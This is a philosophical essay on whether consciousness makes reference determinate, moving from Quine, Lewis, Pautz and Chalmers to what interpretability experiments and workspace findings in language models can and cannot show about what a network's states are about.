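Strawson held that God could tell what he, Strawson, was thinking about from the character of his experience and his causal circumstances. But we can ask, without assuming that thinking has a special feel, whether a perfect reasoner could work out what people's words refer to from the physical facts alone. If she could, experience would not be needed to settle reference. If she also needed to know what people see, hear and feel, ordinary sensory experience might play the role that Graham, Horgan and Tienson give to an experience of thinking.

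### Chalmers's scrutability base

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment. He thought it could work out the whole past and future. Chalmers (2012), in *Constructing the World*, keeps the idea but gives the intellect more to start from, because Laplace's facts may not be enough. If the laws of nature leave the future open, the present may not settle who will win tomorrow's election. The intellect also might not know what seeing red is like if it had never experienced colour, and it might not know that today is Tuesday.

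A truth is scrutable from a class of base truths if an ideal reasoner could know, by reasoning alone, that it holds if they do. The base has to be limited, because the thesis that every truth is scrutable would be trivial if the base could include, say, one enormous number that encoded the entire state of the world. deRosset (2015), reviewing the book, identifies the most important base as PQTI, which combines four kinds of truth:

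- **P:** physical truths
- **Q:** truths about what conscious experiences are like
- **T:** a "that's all" clause, which says that the world contains nothing beyond what the other truths require
- **I:** indexical truths, which tell the reasoner who she is and what time it is now

The "that's all" clause lets a reasoner work out negative truths. Without it, she could list everything physical and still not know whether there were also ghosts.

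The thesis that all truths are scrutable from PQTI need not contradict Quine, because it concerns the truth of sentences, which rival interpretations leave unchanged. The reasoner could work out that "Flopsy is a rabbit" is true, but the sentence is also true under the permuted interpretation. She could even work out that "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is true, but so could someone for whom "refers" had been permuted too. Chalmers also restricts the thesis to determinate truths. An ideal reasoner therefore need not be able to work out whether a borderline case of a big number is big, or whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to their stages if no fact settles the matter.

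The framework is still useful for sorting the possible answers to Quine. Chalmers points out that if every truth is scrutable from the fundamental truths, then a claim that is not scrutable from anything more fundamental is either fundamental or not true. So if "rabbit" determinately refers to rabbits and not to their stages, either a reasoner could deduce this from more basic facts or it is a basic fact. Lewis and Pautz both try to explain how she could deduce it, but they disagree about whether the base must include Q.

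### What a Martian could work out

The philosopher Laurence BonJour argues in *What Is It Like to Be a Human (Instead of a Bat)?* that physical knowledge would not be enough to deduce what someone is thinking about. He imagines a Martian scientist who has complete knowledge of a man's brain while the man is thinking about dogs. The Martian has the same concept of a dog as we do, and has found the brain state that goes with the thought. BonJour maintains that the Martian still could not deduce that the man is thinking about dogs rather than cats, radishes or typewriters. The Martian would know how the state is connected with other brain states, but quite different sets of concepts could be connected in the same pattern, and permutations provide exact examples of this.

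However, the Martian can use only facts about the inside of the man's head. BonJour imposes this limit because people can tell what they are thinking without investigating their surroundings. He allows that causal history may help to determine that a thought is about dogs rather than a lookalike species on another planet, but he thinks the thought also has an inner core of content, perhaps the idea of a medium-sized hairy animal with a distinctive shape. The physical truths in PQTI also cover every dog the man has met and every use of the word "dog" he has heard, which might be enough to exclude radishes. BonJour's example therefore leaves open whether someone who knew all the physical truths could deduce what the man was thinking about.

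### Lewis's procedure

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. As Pautz presents Lewis's answer, Karl has a certain belief or desire if and only if the best interpretation of him includes it, or, if several tie for best, all of them do. An interpretation here assigns beliefs and desires to a person, whereas Quine's and Putnam's interpretations assign objects to words. The best interpretation is the one that best satisfies a few general principles about belief and desire, given the facts about how Karl and others of his kind function. An interpretation can be the best even if nobody has found it.

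Suppose that Karl is in front of a round thing and reaches for it. We could interpret him as wanting a round thing and believing that one is in front of him, or as wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake and believing that one is in front of him. Lewis's first principle is that people's beliefs and desires tend to make their behaviour rational. Both interpretations satisfy this principle, since reaching makes sense either way.

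Lewis therefore added a principle of humanity, or charity, that people tend to have reasonable beliefs and desires. Some are reasonable in themselves, and others are reasonable given the person's history of sensory experience. A brain in a vat could have many reasonable beliefs that are all false. If Karl has the visual experience of something round, it is more reasonable for him to believe that a round thing is there than that a saucer of mud is. Wanting mud for its own sake would also be unreasonable.

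Pautz finds a gap in this procedure, which he calls the problem of evidence. Lewis seems to have assumed that the physical facts about Karl include his evidence. But Karl's evidence depends on his experiences, which represent things as round or red. Something has to determine what those experiences represent before the humanity principle can determine what he believes.

Lewis suggested elsewhere that a state typically caused by round things before the eyes is a good candidate for the visual experience of something round. Pautz objects that this is too simple, because round things also cause beliefs, as well as states deep in the visual system that are not experiences. Round things affect Karl only through light and activity in his retinas, so the account must also explain why his experience represents the object and not the light or the retinal activity. A more complicated rule might deal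 with such cases, but Lewis needed principles that ordinary people implicitly know about the mind, and such a rule could hardly be among them.

Lewis also cannot use behaviour to fix Karl's perceptual beliefs and then choose the experiences that would make those beliefs reasonable. This would be circular, because he has already used the experiences to fix the beliefs.

### Adding experience to the base

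Pautz keeps Lewis's procedure but adds Karl's experiences to the facts it starts from. He calls the result phenomenal functionalism. Applied to Karl, it works as follows:

1. Karl has a visual experience of a round thing. Having it consists in being conscious of a certain content, which involves properties such as shape and colour. This relation of being conscious of a content is basic, so we cannot define it in physical or functional terms.
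2. The experience gives Karl evidence that there is a round thing in front of him.
3. By the humanity principle, an interpretation on which he believes this is better than one on which he believes that there is a saucer of mud.
4. Karl reaches out. This makes sense if he wants a round thing and believes that reaching will get him one.
5. The best interpretation therefore includes these beliefs and this desire, so Karl has them.

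The experience in the first step is purely sensory. The physical facts still matter, because they include what Karl is disposed to do, and his surroundings help determine whether his beliefs are about water or something that merely resembles it. But if Karl were a brain in a vat, he could still believe that there was something round in front of him, because he would have the experience of seeing it, and would try to reach for it and have the experience of doing so.

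Experience can give some words their meaning fairly directly. For example, Karl might accept "Round is *that* shape" while seeing or hallucinating something round. In Pautz's account, the sentence "2 + 2 = 4" instead gets its content from how Karl uses it and from a preference for natural meanings. Karl counts as believing that content because he accepts and understands the sentence.

### Numbers, parts and permutations

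In 2007 Williams described an interpretation on which all thought and language is about arithmetic. This is possible because the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem supplies countable domains, whose members can be whole numbers. "Flopsy" could then name the number 4, and "is a rabbit" could be true of certain numbers, including 4. Even "That is square", said of a tile, would be about numbers.

Pautz answers that perceptual experience is typically not evidence for arithmetical beliefs. When Karl sees a square tile, he has good reason to believe that something is square, but no reason to believe a proposition about numbers. The arithmetical interpretation would disconnect his beliefs from his evidence, so the humanity principle counts heavily against it. This is a good reply to the interpretation as it stands, because truths of arithmetic hold whatever Karl sees, and so what he sees could not explain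 why he believes them.

But someone could adapt the interpretation as Putnam adapted "cat" and "mat", by letting "square" stand for different numbers in different possible circumstances. If there are at least as many numbers as objects, each object can be assigned its own number, and in each circumstance "square" can be true of just the numbers assigned to things that are square in that circumstance. "That is square" is then true exactly when the tile is square. If evidence supports a belief by making it likely to be true, seeing the tile supports the reinterpreted belief just as well as the ordinary one.

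The same difficulty arises for Quine's and Putnam's rival interpretations. Seeing Flopsy is equally good evidence for a rabbit and for undetached rabbit parts, because neither is ever present without the other. On the permuted interpretation, the belief that Flopsy is white becomes the belief that Paris is the image of something white. These beliefs are true in the same circumstances, so whatever makes one likely makes the other likely. By contrast, the humanity principle excludes saucers of mud because Karl could see something round when there was no mud there.

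Pautz can also appeal to naturalness. He reports that Lewis derived a preference for natural contents from the humanity principle, and he illustrates it with Nelson Goodman's colour word "grue". Roughly, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but it is more reasonable to expect other emeralds to be green than grue. Similarly, it may be more reasonable to believe that Flopsy is white than that Paris is the image of something white.

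This probably does exclude permutations, but it makes experience less important. In discussing Putnam in 1984, Lewis applied the test of naturalness directly to the things words might refer to, without mentioning anyone's evidence. A creature without experience could pass that test. Lewis also remarked that starting with people's thoughts and then turning to their words would move Putnam's problem rather than avoid it.

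Undetached parts are harder to exclude by naturalness, because a rabbit's ear is not a strange or artificial object. To exclude them, Pautz relies on the content of experience, as when his hunter Elmer experiences attending to the whole rabbit. If sensory experience is determinately about whole rabbits, it can make beliefs determinately about them too. But phenomenal functionalism assumes that experience is determinate in this way, which was the point in question about seeing.

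### Fixing a few basic concepts

*Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, an online supplement to Chalmers's book, gives experience a different role. He thinks we can explain what most expressions refer to by their connections with a few primitive concepts. Acquaintance, which probably depends on consciousness, fixes what we mean by our concepts of experiences, of colours as they appear to us, and of "I" and "now". How we use them in inference fixes what we mean by the concepts of logic and mathematics, and perhaps the concept of a law of nature.

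Chalmers leaves any choices that remain open to naturalness or to norms of good reasoning. In an example based on Kripke's puzzle, someone who accepts "65 + 78 = 5" can still mean addition by "+", because she is being irrational and ought to have given a different answer.

If this is right, an ideal reasoner could not do without consciousness, since consciousness would help give meaning to the words we use to state the base. But it is doubtful that the rest would follow. The woman who was acquainted with an experience, E, still needed the word "causes" to connect E with Flopsy and not with Paris. If the reference of "causes" depends on the inferences people make with it, a permuted meaning would fit equally well, because it keeps every valid inference valid. We would again have to appeal to naturalness to choose between the two meanings. Chalmers calls his account a brief sketch and says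 it needs an enormous amount of work.

### Interpreting a creature without experience

Pautz thinks that his theory explains why only creatures with experience, or members of a community that has it, can have determinate beliefs. He imagines a community of zombies, who resemble us as closely as possible but have no experiences. An ideal interpreter knows all the physical facts about them and reasons perfectly. The argument can be set out like this:

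1. A zombie has no sensory experience and therefore no experiential evidence.
2. So the interpreter cannot exclude deviant interpretations by asking which beliefs are reasonable given the zombie's evidence.
3. So the interpreter cannot deduce that the zombie has beliefs with one content and not another.
4. This is some evidence that the zombie has no determinate beliefs.

Pautz is inclined to say that zombies have no beliefs at all, though he accepts that this may be a dispute about the word "belief".

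The interpreter has more to go on than the second step suggests. According to the humanity principle, some desires are reasonable or unreasonable in themselves, so the interpreter could object that it makes no sense to want a saucer of mud for its own sake. Zombie Karl would also have states that round things regularly cause and that guide his hand towards them. These states would do much of what evidence does, since they would make some beliefs more appropriate than others. The interpreter would have to explain why these states carry information about the round thing and not about light or the retina, which is the difficulty Pautz raised for Lewis. This difficulty is serious, but it does not show that the question has no answer.

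Even if the interpreter could not deduce what the zombie believed, there might still be a fact about it. BonJour's Martian could not deduce what the man was thinking, but BonJour never doubts that the man was thinking about dogs. He infers that there are facts beyond the physical ones. Soames thinks the physical facts may determine what we mean even though we cannot deduce it from them. We are confident that our own thoughts are determinate, so in our own case we have a reason to accept one of these explanations rather than conclude that there is no fact. We have no such reason with zombies, and our judgement about them will depend on the theory of belief we already accept.

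Pautz replies that anyone who agrees with Soames should at least sketch a theory of *how* physical facts select one content for a zombie's belief. So many attempts have failed that he doubts anyone will succeed. His pessimism is reasonable, but it is based on the record of past theories, not on what an ideal interpreter could deduce.

Schroeter (2014) argues in *Scrutability and Epistemic Updating* that the stronger scrutability theses depend on controversial views about how we should answer questions of the form "What is *x*?" She thinks semantic externalists, who hold that what a word means depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, have good reason to reject these views. If she is right, the physical facts might fix what a word refers to even if we could not deduce its reference from them.

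Pautz accepts something similar about experience. He believes that physical conditions inside the body determine which contents we are conscious of, but that nobody could deduce the contents from those conditions. So he cannot hold in general that there is no fact where deduction fails. He can treat beliefs differently because he defines them by the best interpretation, which an ideal interpreter should be able to find by reasoning. But then the conclusion about zombies depends on his theory and gives that theory little independent support.

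### What makes an interpretation best

Pautz admits that his theory is incomplete until someone says what makes an interpretation the best one. The principles can conflict. For example, a man may always walk around ladders, even those bolted securely to a wall. The belief that ladders bring bad luck explains this behaviour better than the belief that they sometimes fall, but only the second belief is reasonable. The procedure does not specify how much reasonableness to give up for a better explanation.

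A theory of reference must also say how much naturalness counts. Lewis thought that naturalness came in degrees, and that we should balance it against how much of a speaker's total theory an interpretation makes true. Chalmers says that if naturalness could overrule people's considered judgements, "Europe" might refer to a rectangular region, because a rectangle is a more natural shape than the one on our maps. Nearly everyone would then be wrong about Europe's borders, which he finds unattractive.

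In more ordinary cases, speakers already take naturalness into account when they judge that "gold" refers to a chemical element and not to a category that also includes fool's gold. Chalmers concludes that naturalness affects reference mostly because speakers intend their words to stand for natural kinds, and that it has at most a limited further role, for example when a speaker's dispositions don't settle what a word refers to.

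Even a slight preference for natural referents would exclude permutations, because they tie with the ordinary interpretation on everything else. The exact weight given to naturalness matters more for rabbits and rabbit stages, because it isn't obvious which are more natural. Metaphysicians who think that ordinary objects *are* momentary stages would presumably choose the stages.

### Taking aboutness as basic

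If nobody can deduce what words and thoughts are about from anything else, then what they are about may be a basic fact. The idea that we cannot reduce aboutness to anything physical goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. Pautz credits Paul Boghossian with pointing out in 1989 that aboutness being basic would make our thoughts determinate without any special experience of thinking, an alternative the determinacy argument left out.

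Graham, Horgan and Tienson might object that this explains nothing. But Pautz argues that they seem committed to something very similar, because they do not explain why thinking of rabbits has one feel and thinking of rabbit parts has another. In his view, they accept basic facts about what thoughts are about and merely add that these facts have a non-sensory feel.

Pautz accepts some basic facts of this kind, since being conscious of a content is a basic relation in his theory. He still thinks his theory is simpler, because it needs no further principles for how thoughts feel. Chalmers similarly concedes that if acquaintance is a basic relation, his own view is close to taking reference as basic, at least for primitive concepts.

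A basic relation of reference could connect "Flopsy" with the whole rabbit, and so exclude her parts, her stages and Paris. But a zombie's word might stand in the same relation to a rabbit, unless a further principle reserved it for conscious creatures. Because the relation would be basic, the ideal reasoner's base would have to include the facts about reference, and it would still include them if the truths about experience were removed.

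## Whether a physicalist gains any determinacy from consciousness

Pautz's theory uses experience to help settle what people think about, but it treats being conscious of something as a basic relation with no physical definition. A physicalist who wants experience to settle reference is in a more awkward position. Physicalists usually hold that the physical facts necessitate the facts about experience, meaning that the physical facts could not hold without them. This leads to a short proof:

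1. The physical facts necessitate the phenomenal facts, which concern what each creature's experience is like.
2. The phenomenal facts necessitate the facts about what thoughts refer to.
3. So the physical facts necessitate the facts about what thoughts refer to.

If a possible world matches ours in every physical respect, then by the first line everyone there has the same experiences as in our world. By the second line, their thoughts also refer to the same things. So no possible world matches ours physically but differs in reference. But the determinacy argument for phenomenal intentionality includes the premise that the physical facts do not fix reference. A physicalist who accepts the second line has to reject that premise.

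Some philosophers will object to the second line because they think reference also depends on the thinker's surroundings. Loar says this of "water", "tiger" and "arthritis", though not of "and", which he thinks gets its meaning from its role in thinking. But we can change the second line to say that the phenomenal facts and the thinker's surroundings together necessitate reference. The surroundings are physical, so the conclusion still follows.

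The proof still allows experience to help explain reference. The arrangement of a key's atoms fixes its shape, and its shape fixes which locks it will open. We still mention the shape when we explain why the key opens the front door, but two keys with the same arrangement of atoms can't differ in shape. For a physicalist, experience could similarly be what connects a brain with rabbits, but it could not settle which of two interpretations is correct if both fit *all* the physical facts equally well. Quine claimed that rival translations would fit even a complete account of the physical facts. A physicalist who thinks experience fixes reference has to reject that claim.

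### What "the physical facts do not fix reference" might mean

A physicalist could keep the premise by taking "the physical facts" to cover only behaviour and surroundings. The brain would fix experience, and experience would help fix reference. Two people could then behave alike in the same surroundings and still refer to different things, because their brains differed.

*Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory* (Pautz 2021) gives an example that supports part of this. On an imaginary planet, every object has a smaller one sealed inside it. Black objects contain red ones, white objects contain green ones, and a very fast chemical process keeps the inner and outer colours paired. Karl, whose species evolved there, looks at a black object. We could say his visual system tracks the outer black or that it tracks the inner red, since the two always occur together. But there must be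 a fact about whether his experience is like seeing black or like seeing red. Pautz concludes that what the visual system tracks does not determine what experience is like. He thinks research in psychophysics and neuroscience shows that the brain determines it.

Someone could reply that being conscious of a colour is one precisely defined kind of tracking, and that Karl tracks the black in this way but not the red. Pautz objects that Karl would then have almost the same relation to both colours, even though being conscious of a colour is very different from not being conscious of it at all.

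If Pautz is right, the brain can settle, through experience, something that behaviour and surroundings leave open, even when the candidates always occur together. But seeing black and seeing red are plainly different experiences, and nobody has shown that experience differs between rabbits and rabbit stages. Graham, Horgan and Tienson's premise also covers the brain, so this reading weakens it.

The premise could instead mean that nobody could deduce reference from the physical facts. Soames thinks those facts may still determine reference. Physicalists often take a similar view of experience. Mandik and Weisberg's *Type-Q Materialism* describes how Chalmers classifies physicalist views. Type-A materialists deny that there is any gap between knowing the physical facts and knowing the facts about experience. Type-B materialists accept the gap but deny that it shows experience is non-physical.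 Type-C materialists expect the gap to close as science advances.

Mandik and Weisberg think that our failure to deduce facts about experience may reflect the current state of our theories. They compare it with the philosopher C. D. Broad's claim that even a "mathematical archangel" could not predict the properties of silver chloride without having seen samples. Physics and chemistry have since made progress that Broad did not foresee, and theories of the brain might make similar progress on experience.

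On this reading, the premise is compatible with physicalism, but the determinacy argument fails because the physical facts might fix reference without experience. A physicalist who says that experience fixes reference is also left with another deduction that nobody can carry out, from facts about the brain to facts about experience.

A physicalist could still gain some understanding, though reference would be no more determinate than before. If a perfect reasoner could work out reference from experience and function, as Pautz hopes, the physicalist would be left with one unexplained step, from brain to experience, instead of two.

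Mandik and Weisberg defend a fourth position, type-Q materialism, which they base on Quine's views. Its supporters reject the distinction between necessary and contingent truths, so they would not accept the proof as worded. The conclusion still follows without that distinction, because if experiences are physical and settle what people refer to, then something physical settles what people refer to.

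The remaining option is to keep the premise as it stands and give up physicalism. Two physically identical people could then refer to different things because their experiences differed. Laws of nature might prevent this in our world by always connecting the same brain states with the same experiences, but it could happen in a world with other laws.

Pautz also describes a similar position, which he calls primitivist physicalism. Its supporters agree with dualists that experiences are distinct from anything in the brain, but they think brain states necessitate these experiences, so zombies are impossible. The proof then applies again, and the physical facts fix reference through necessities that nobody can explain.

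### Pautz's dilemma

Pautz asks defenders of a special feel of thinking what this feel is. He considers three answers, which are that it is identical with a neural property, that it is identical with a functional property, and that it is basic.

Suppose first that the feel of thinking that two plus two equals four is a property of the brain, M, described by how neurons fire and affect one another. M alone then guarantees that whoever has it is thinking that two plus two equals four. But thinking this relates a person to the numbers two and four, and thinking that a ball is round relates her to roundness. A brain that had always been isolated in a vat could have the same neural properties without ever having tracked or handled anything round. Pautz argues that no general rule takes us from firing rates and internal causes to what a brain is thinking about. Denying that contents exist, as Kriegel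 does, would not help, because a thought would still be accurate of some actual situations and not others, and something would have to connect it with those situations.

Suppose a rule pairs one brain state with Flopsy and another with Paris. A permuted rule that swaps Flopsy and Paris would fit the facts about the neurons equally well. Naturalness might favour the first rule, but experience would play no part in that.

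Pautz later added an argument that the feel and the brain state can't be identical. The experience of thinking that 68 plus 57 equals 125 is, by its nature, true if and only if 68 plus 57 equals 125. But we can describe any brain state completely without mentioning numbers, so no brain state has this truth condition by its nature. Identical things share all their properties, so the two are distinct.

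A type-B materialist can reply that a complete neural description might leave out something true of the brain state, just as a chemist could describe a glass of water atom by atom without using the word "water". The reply weakens the argument from identity, but it leaves unexplained what links M with addition.

The functional answer provides a link, because the feel of believing that there is a picture on the wall might be the property of having a state that pictures typically cause, that combines with desires to produce certain actions, and so on. An isolated brain is then no longer a difficulty, because it may lack that property. But the familiar problems for physical theories of content return. Hares seen in poor light also cause people to think "rabbit", so we need to explain why the thought is about rabbits and not about rabbits-or-hares. The problems about retinal activity, rabbit stages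 and Kripke's quus also remain.

Pautz argues that saying the functional property has a feel doesn't help solve these problems. Philosophers who say it has a feel accept the same causes, functions and inferences as those who say it doesn't. If some of those facts rule out reference to rabbit stages, they do so on either view. Graham, Horgan and Tienson can't accept the functional answer anyway, because they hold that the feel of a thought is intrinsic to the thinker.

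If the feel is basic, we need laws to say which brain states produce which feels. One might say that anyone in a certain brain state has the experience of thinking that 68 plus 57 equals 125. Pautz has three objections:

- There would have to be a great many of these laws, because there are so many possible thoughts. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had already complained in 1959 about needing unexplained laws for sensations alone.
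- The laws would be arbitrary. Nothing about a pattern of firing neurons makes it a better match for addition than for quus.
- Some thoughts are less determinate than others. "68 plus 57 equals 125" seems perfectly precise, but "democracy is in trouble" does not, and the laws would not explain why.

In reply to the third objection, Philip Goff suggested that some brain states produce experiences with indeterminate contents. Pautz would rather explain the difference between determinate and indeterminate thoughts by how people use the words and how natural the possible meanings are. Pautz's explanation is more informative, but if it works for indeterminate thoughts, it may also work for determinate ones, which would make the special laws unnecessary.

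If laws of this kind existed, they would exclude permutations. A law could pair a brain state with thinking of Flopsy-like animals and not with thinking of their images under π. But nobody could discover by observation which law held, since a permuted law would predict the same behaviour and brain activity. Only someone who already knew what she was thinking about could tell the laws apart, and her reports could be reinterpreted too.

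### Replies from Kriegel, Mendelovici and Papineau

Kriegel is sympathetic to the functional answer. According to Pautz, Kriegel holds that a conscious state has its content because it has the function of indicating a response-dependent property, a property things have because of how they affect us. Pautz also credits Kriegel with the suggestion that identifying some of these functional properties with a non-sensory feel gives the theory an advantage over ordinary physical accounts. Pautz can't see how this identification would help with Quine's problem or any of the others.

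Explaining aboutness by consciousness also risks circularity. Kriegel points out that some theories explain consciousness by aboutness. On one of these, a state is conscious because the same person has another state about it. We can't accept such a theory and then explain all aboutness by consciousness. Kriegel's own account can avoid the circle if indicating is a purely physical relation, from which both consciousness and the rest of aboutness follow. But then that physical relation has to determine whether we refer to rabbits or rabbit stages.

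Mendelovici's approach suggests a way to need fewer laws. According to Pautz, she might limit built-in content to simple thoughts closely related to perception. A few laws for colours and shapes would be much less objectionable than a law for every thought about democracy. But "rabbit" is not such a simple concept, so something else would have to explain how it refers.

Mendelovici also argues that experience does represent the world. Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, reports her example of a brain in a vat that receives all its signals from a computer. When the brain has an experience of a yellow ball, the computer's registers are usually in their "yellow ball" state. If the experience represents whatever normally goes with it, it represents that state and is usually accurate. But Mendelovici thinks the brain is clearly mistaken about something, because the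 world does not match the picture its experience presents.

The registers in this example work like Quine's proxies. Each kind of thing that the brain seems to see has a counterpart in the computer, so the brain's thoughts are true if we interpret them as being about those counterparts. Mendelovici argues that experience rules out this interpretation.

Papineau shares the intuition that the brain is mistaken, but he cannot make sense of "conforming" to experience. Mendelovici presumably does not mean that things outside the mind resemble experiences. She might mean that experiences are accurate when the world has the power to produce them. But the computer has that power, so the brain's experience would be accurate after all.

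Papineau thinks an experience is an inner item that is "representationally dumb" by itself. It represents a yellow ball only because of how such experiences happen to be related to a person's environment. This view does not depend on physicalism, and he thinks that even if experiences were made of some special mental stuff, that would not help explain how they represent anything. If he is right, a dualist gains no more determinacy from consciousness than a physicalist does.

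This is a serious challenge to anyone who says that experience points beyond itself without explaining how. But Papineau's view also faces a difficulty. If representation consists only of relations to the environment, either those relations alone must rule out rabbit stages and permuted assignments of reference, or he has to accept that reference is to some extent indeterminate.

Papineau also rejects Pautz's claim that sensory experiences represent things by their nature. He argues that conscious sensory properties have causes and effects, but representing something is a relation to an abstract content, and such a relation can't be a cause. The sensory property must therefore be something other than representing. Pautz answers that a property can be a cause if it depends on the physical facts in the right way. Papineau accepts this for other mental properties, but says science has found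 no causes that consist in representing abstract things. He adds that Pautz avoids the argument only by giving up on explaining how experience represents.

Papineau's argument about causes depends on a disputed view of what contents are. His complaint about explanation is harder to answer, because Pautz agrees that being conscious of a content is a basic relation.

### What follows for a neural network

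An artificial neural network can answer questions about rabbits, and we can ask whether its word "rabbit" refers to rabbits in particular. If all the facts about the network are physical, then by the proof, experience can help make its reference determinate only if the physical facts make it determinate. The three accounts of experience have different consequences for whether this happens.

If experience is a biological property of brain tissue, a network running on computer chips does not have it, even if the network is organized like a brain. If reference also requires experience, the network's words refer determinately only as a parrot's or a book's might, by borrowing their reference from people who use those words. But Pautz calls the relevant property "neuro-computational", and a network might share the computational part. We would still need to know what connects that computation with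 rabbits.

If experience is a matter of functional organization, a network running on chips, with the right organization and the right relations to the world, would have the same experience as a person, and its thoughts would be just as determinate. But to show that its thoughts are determinate, we would need a functional theory on which they refer to rabbits and not to rabbit stages or permuted objects. We could apply that theory to the network without first finding out whether it was conscious.

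Some functional theories also make content depend on a system's past. On Kriegel's theory, states represent things because of their functions, and Pautz notes that such functions require a history. Two networks with identical connections could then differ in content because one learned from pictures of rabbits and the other came about by accident.

If basic laws connect physical states with experience, whether a network has experiences depends on which physical states those laws cover. Pautz reports Strawson's speculation that the feel of thinking depends on neural activity near the sensory regions of the brain. A law about such regions would not apply to a network, but a law about patterns of information processing might. If the laws are contingent, a conscious network would also have non-physical properties, contrary to what we supposed, and a physically identical network could lack them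 in a world with different laws. If the laws are necessary, the network's physical state would determine what it was thinking about, but we could not work it out from the physical facts alone.

### A workspace in a language model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence that bears on the functional account. They started from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain contains many specialized processes that mostly work separately. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace, where many of these processes can use it. People can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

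The researchers looked for something similar inside language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change to a model's internal activity affected its chances of producing each word, or part of a word, immediately or later. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts to list the words that each internal state tends to make the model produce. They then used these lists to identify a limited set of internal representations and tested what those representations did.

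In one experiment, researchers asked a model to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model copied the sentence correctly, and in nearly every trial a word for the unrelated concept appeared among the top five on the list at some point. The same thing happened when they told the model *not* to think about the concept. When they suppressed the whole set of representations, the model still produced fluent text but did poorly on more complex reasoning.

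Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the set has many of the functional properties of a workspace, but they also list differences from the brain. Information passes through the model's layers in one direction for each word, whereas signals in the brain's workspace travel back and forth. The model has no clearly separate specialized processors, and it is unclear whether anything in it matches the sudden, competitive way information is thought to enter the brain's workspace. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report was still changing while they prepared their commentary, partly in response to their questions.

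None of this is evidence that the model has experiences, and the researchers take no position on the relation between accessible information and subjective experience. Someone who thinks that experience is biological can accept every result and still deny that the model is conscious. The results would support the conclusion that it is conscious only for someone who already believed that having such a workspace is enough for experience.

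Even that person would not learn what the model's words refer to. The method labels an internal state "spider" because the state makes the model likely to produce the word "spider", and a permutation could assign that word a different referent without changing any of the measurements. Workspace theory explains how a representation becomes available for reasoning and report, but it does not explain how the representation comes to be about something, either before it enters the workspace or once it is there.

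## What interventions on a neural network can and cannot separate

Researchers can record the activity of every unit in an artificial neural network, change any of it, and run the network again, which nobody can do with a living brain. If such experiments settled what the network's states are about, we would not have to ask whether it has experiences.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the task as working out a system's beliefs and goals from computational facts about it and relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis set a similar task with Karl, but we can know nearly all the facts about a network's inner workings. Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system that lists a network's attitudes as they change. An entry might record that the network has the goal of winning a chess game, or that it gives a certain move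 an 80 per cent chance of winning.

Two principles guide most current methods. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. According to the use principle, it represents what it leads the system to act on or talk about. Researchers often combine them, as in a 2023 experiment that Chalmers describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify which pieces were on which squares from the network's internal activity. The probe's success showed only that the information was present, and the network might not have used it. So the researchers changed the activity associated with a black piece on one square to the activity associated with a white one. The network then made moves that suited a white piece on that square.

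Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activity of a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that was strongly active when a text or picture was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model's output kept returning to the bridge. Chalmers notes that other bridges can also activate the direction, so it may stand for something broader, but further tests could settle that.

### Exchanging states between two runs

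Researchers often want to know how a network gets its answers as well as what information it holds. Suppose we think that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. Our proposed algorithm has a variable, S, for the sum of the first two numbers, and we think that a certain group of units holds its value. We can test this with an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. If we are right, the units hold 3, and the output is 6.
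2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. The units should now hold 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the activity of those units with their activity from the run on 4, 5 and 6.
4. If the units hold S, the output should be 9 + 3, or 12.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that interventions on either have matching effects. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

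The test shows that a group of units behaves like S, but not whether the network is adding carrots or euros. A causal abstraction therefore still needs an interpretation before it is about anything.

### A network that detects rabbits

Imagine a network connected to a camera. Its unit R is active exactly when a rabbit, and therefore an undetached rabbit part, is in view. When R is active, the network prints "gavagai".

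| Intervention | Result | If R represents a rabbit | If R represents an undetached rabbit part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch R on while the field is empty | Prints "gavagai" | It responds as if a rabbit were there | It responds as if a rabbit part were there |
| Switch R off while a rabbit is in view | Prints nothing | It responds as if no rabbit were there | It responds as if no rabbit part were there |

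Interchange interventions can't separate the two readings either. We would have to copy R's activity from a scene with a rabbit but no undetached rabbit part, or the other way round, and there are no such scenes.

Demichelis (2024) argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that machine learning systems face Quine's problem of inscrutability. In his example, all the wolves in a system's training pictures stood in snow, so the system came to treat "wolf" as a label for snow. But we can show the system a picture of a wolf on grass and one of a snowy field without a wolf, and see which it labels "wolf". These pictures supply evidence that the training pictures lacked, but no picture would help with R.

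Now give the network a tracking index, a number that it attaches to each region of the image. The regions that show one rabbit's ear and foot share an index and keep it as the rabbit moves. A counter, N, holds the number of different indices in use, and the network opens that many hutch doors. With one rabbit in view, N is 1. Several interventions favour the reading on which the network represents whole rabbits:

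- **Copy N from a scene with two rabbits.** Two doors open, as they should if N counts rabbits. If N counted undetached parts, it would have been far above 2 in both scenes.
- **Change the index of the foot but not of the ear.** N rises to 2 and a second door opens, as if the ear and the foot were parts of different animals. If each part had an index of its own, the foot would already have had a different index from the ear, and this change would not have raised the count.
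- **Give two rabbits the same index.** N falls to 1, as if there were only one animal.

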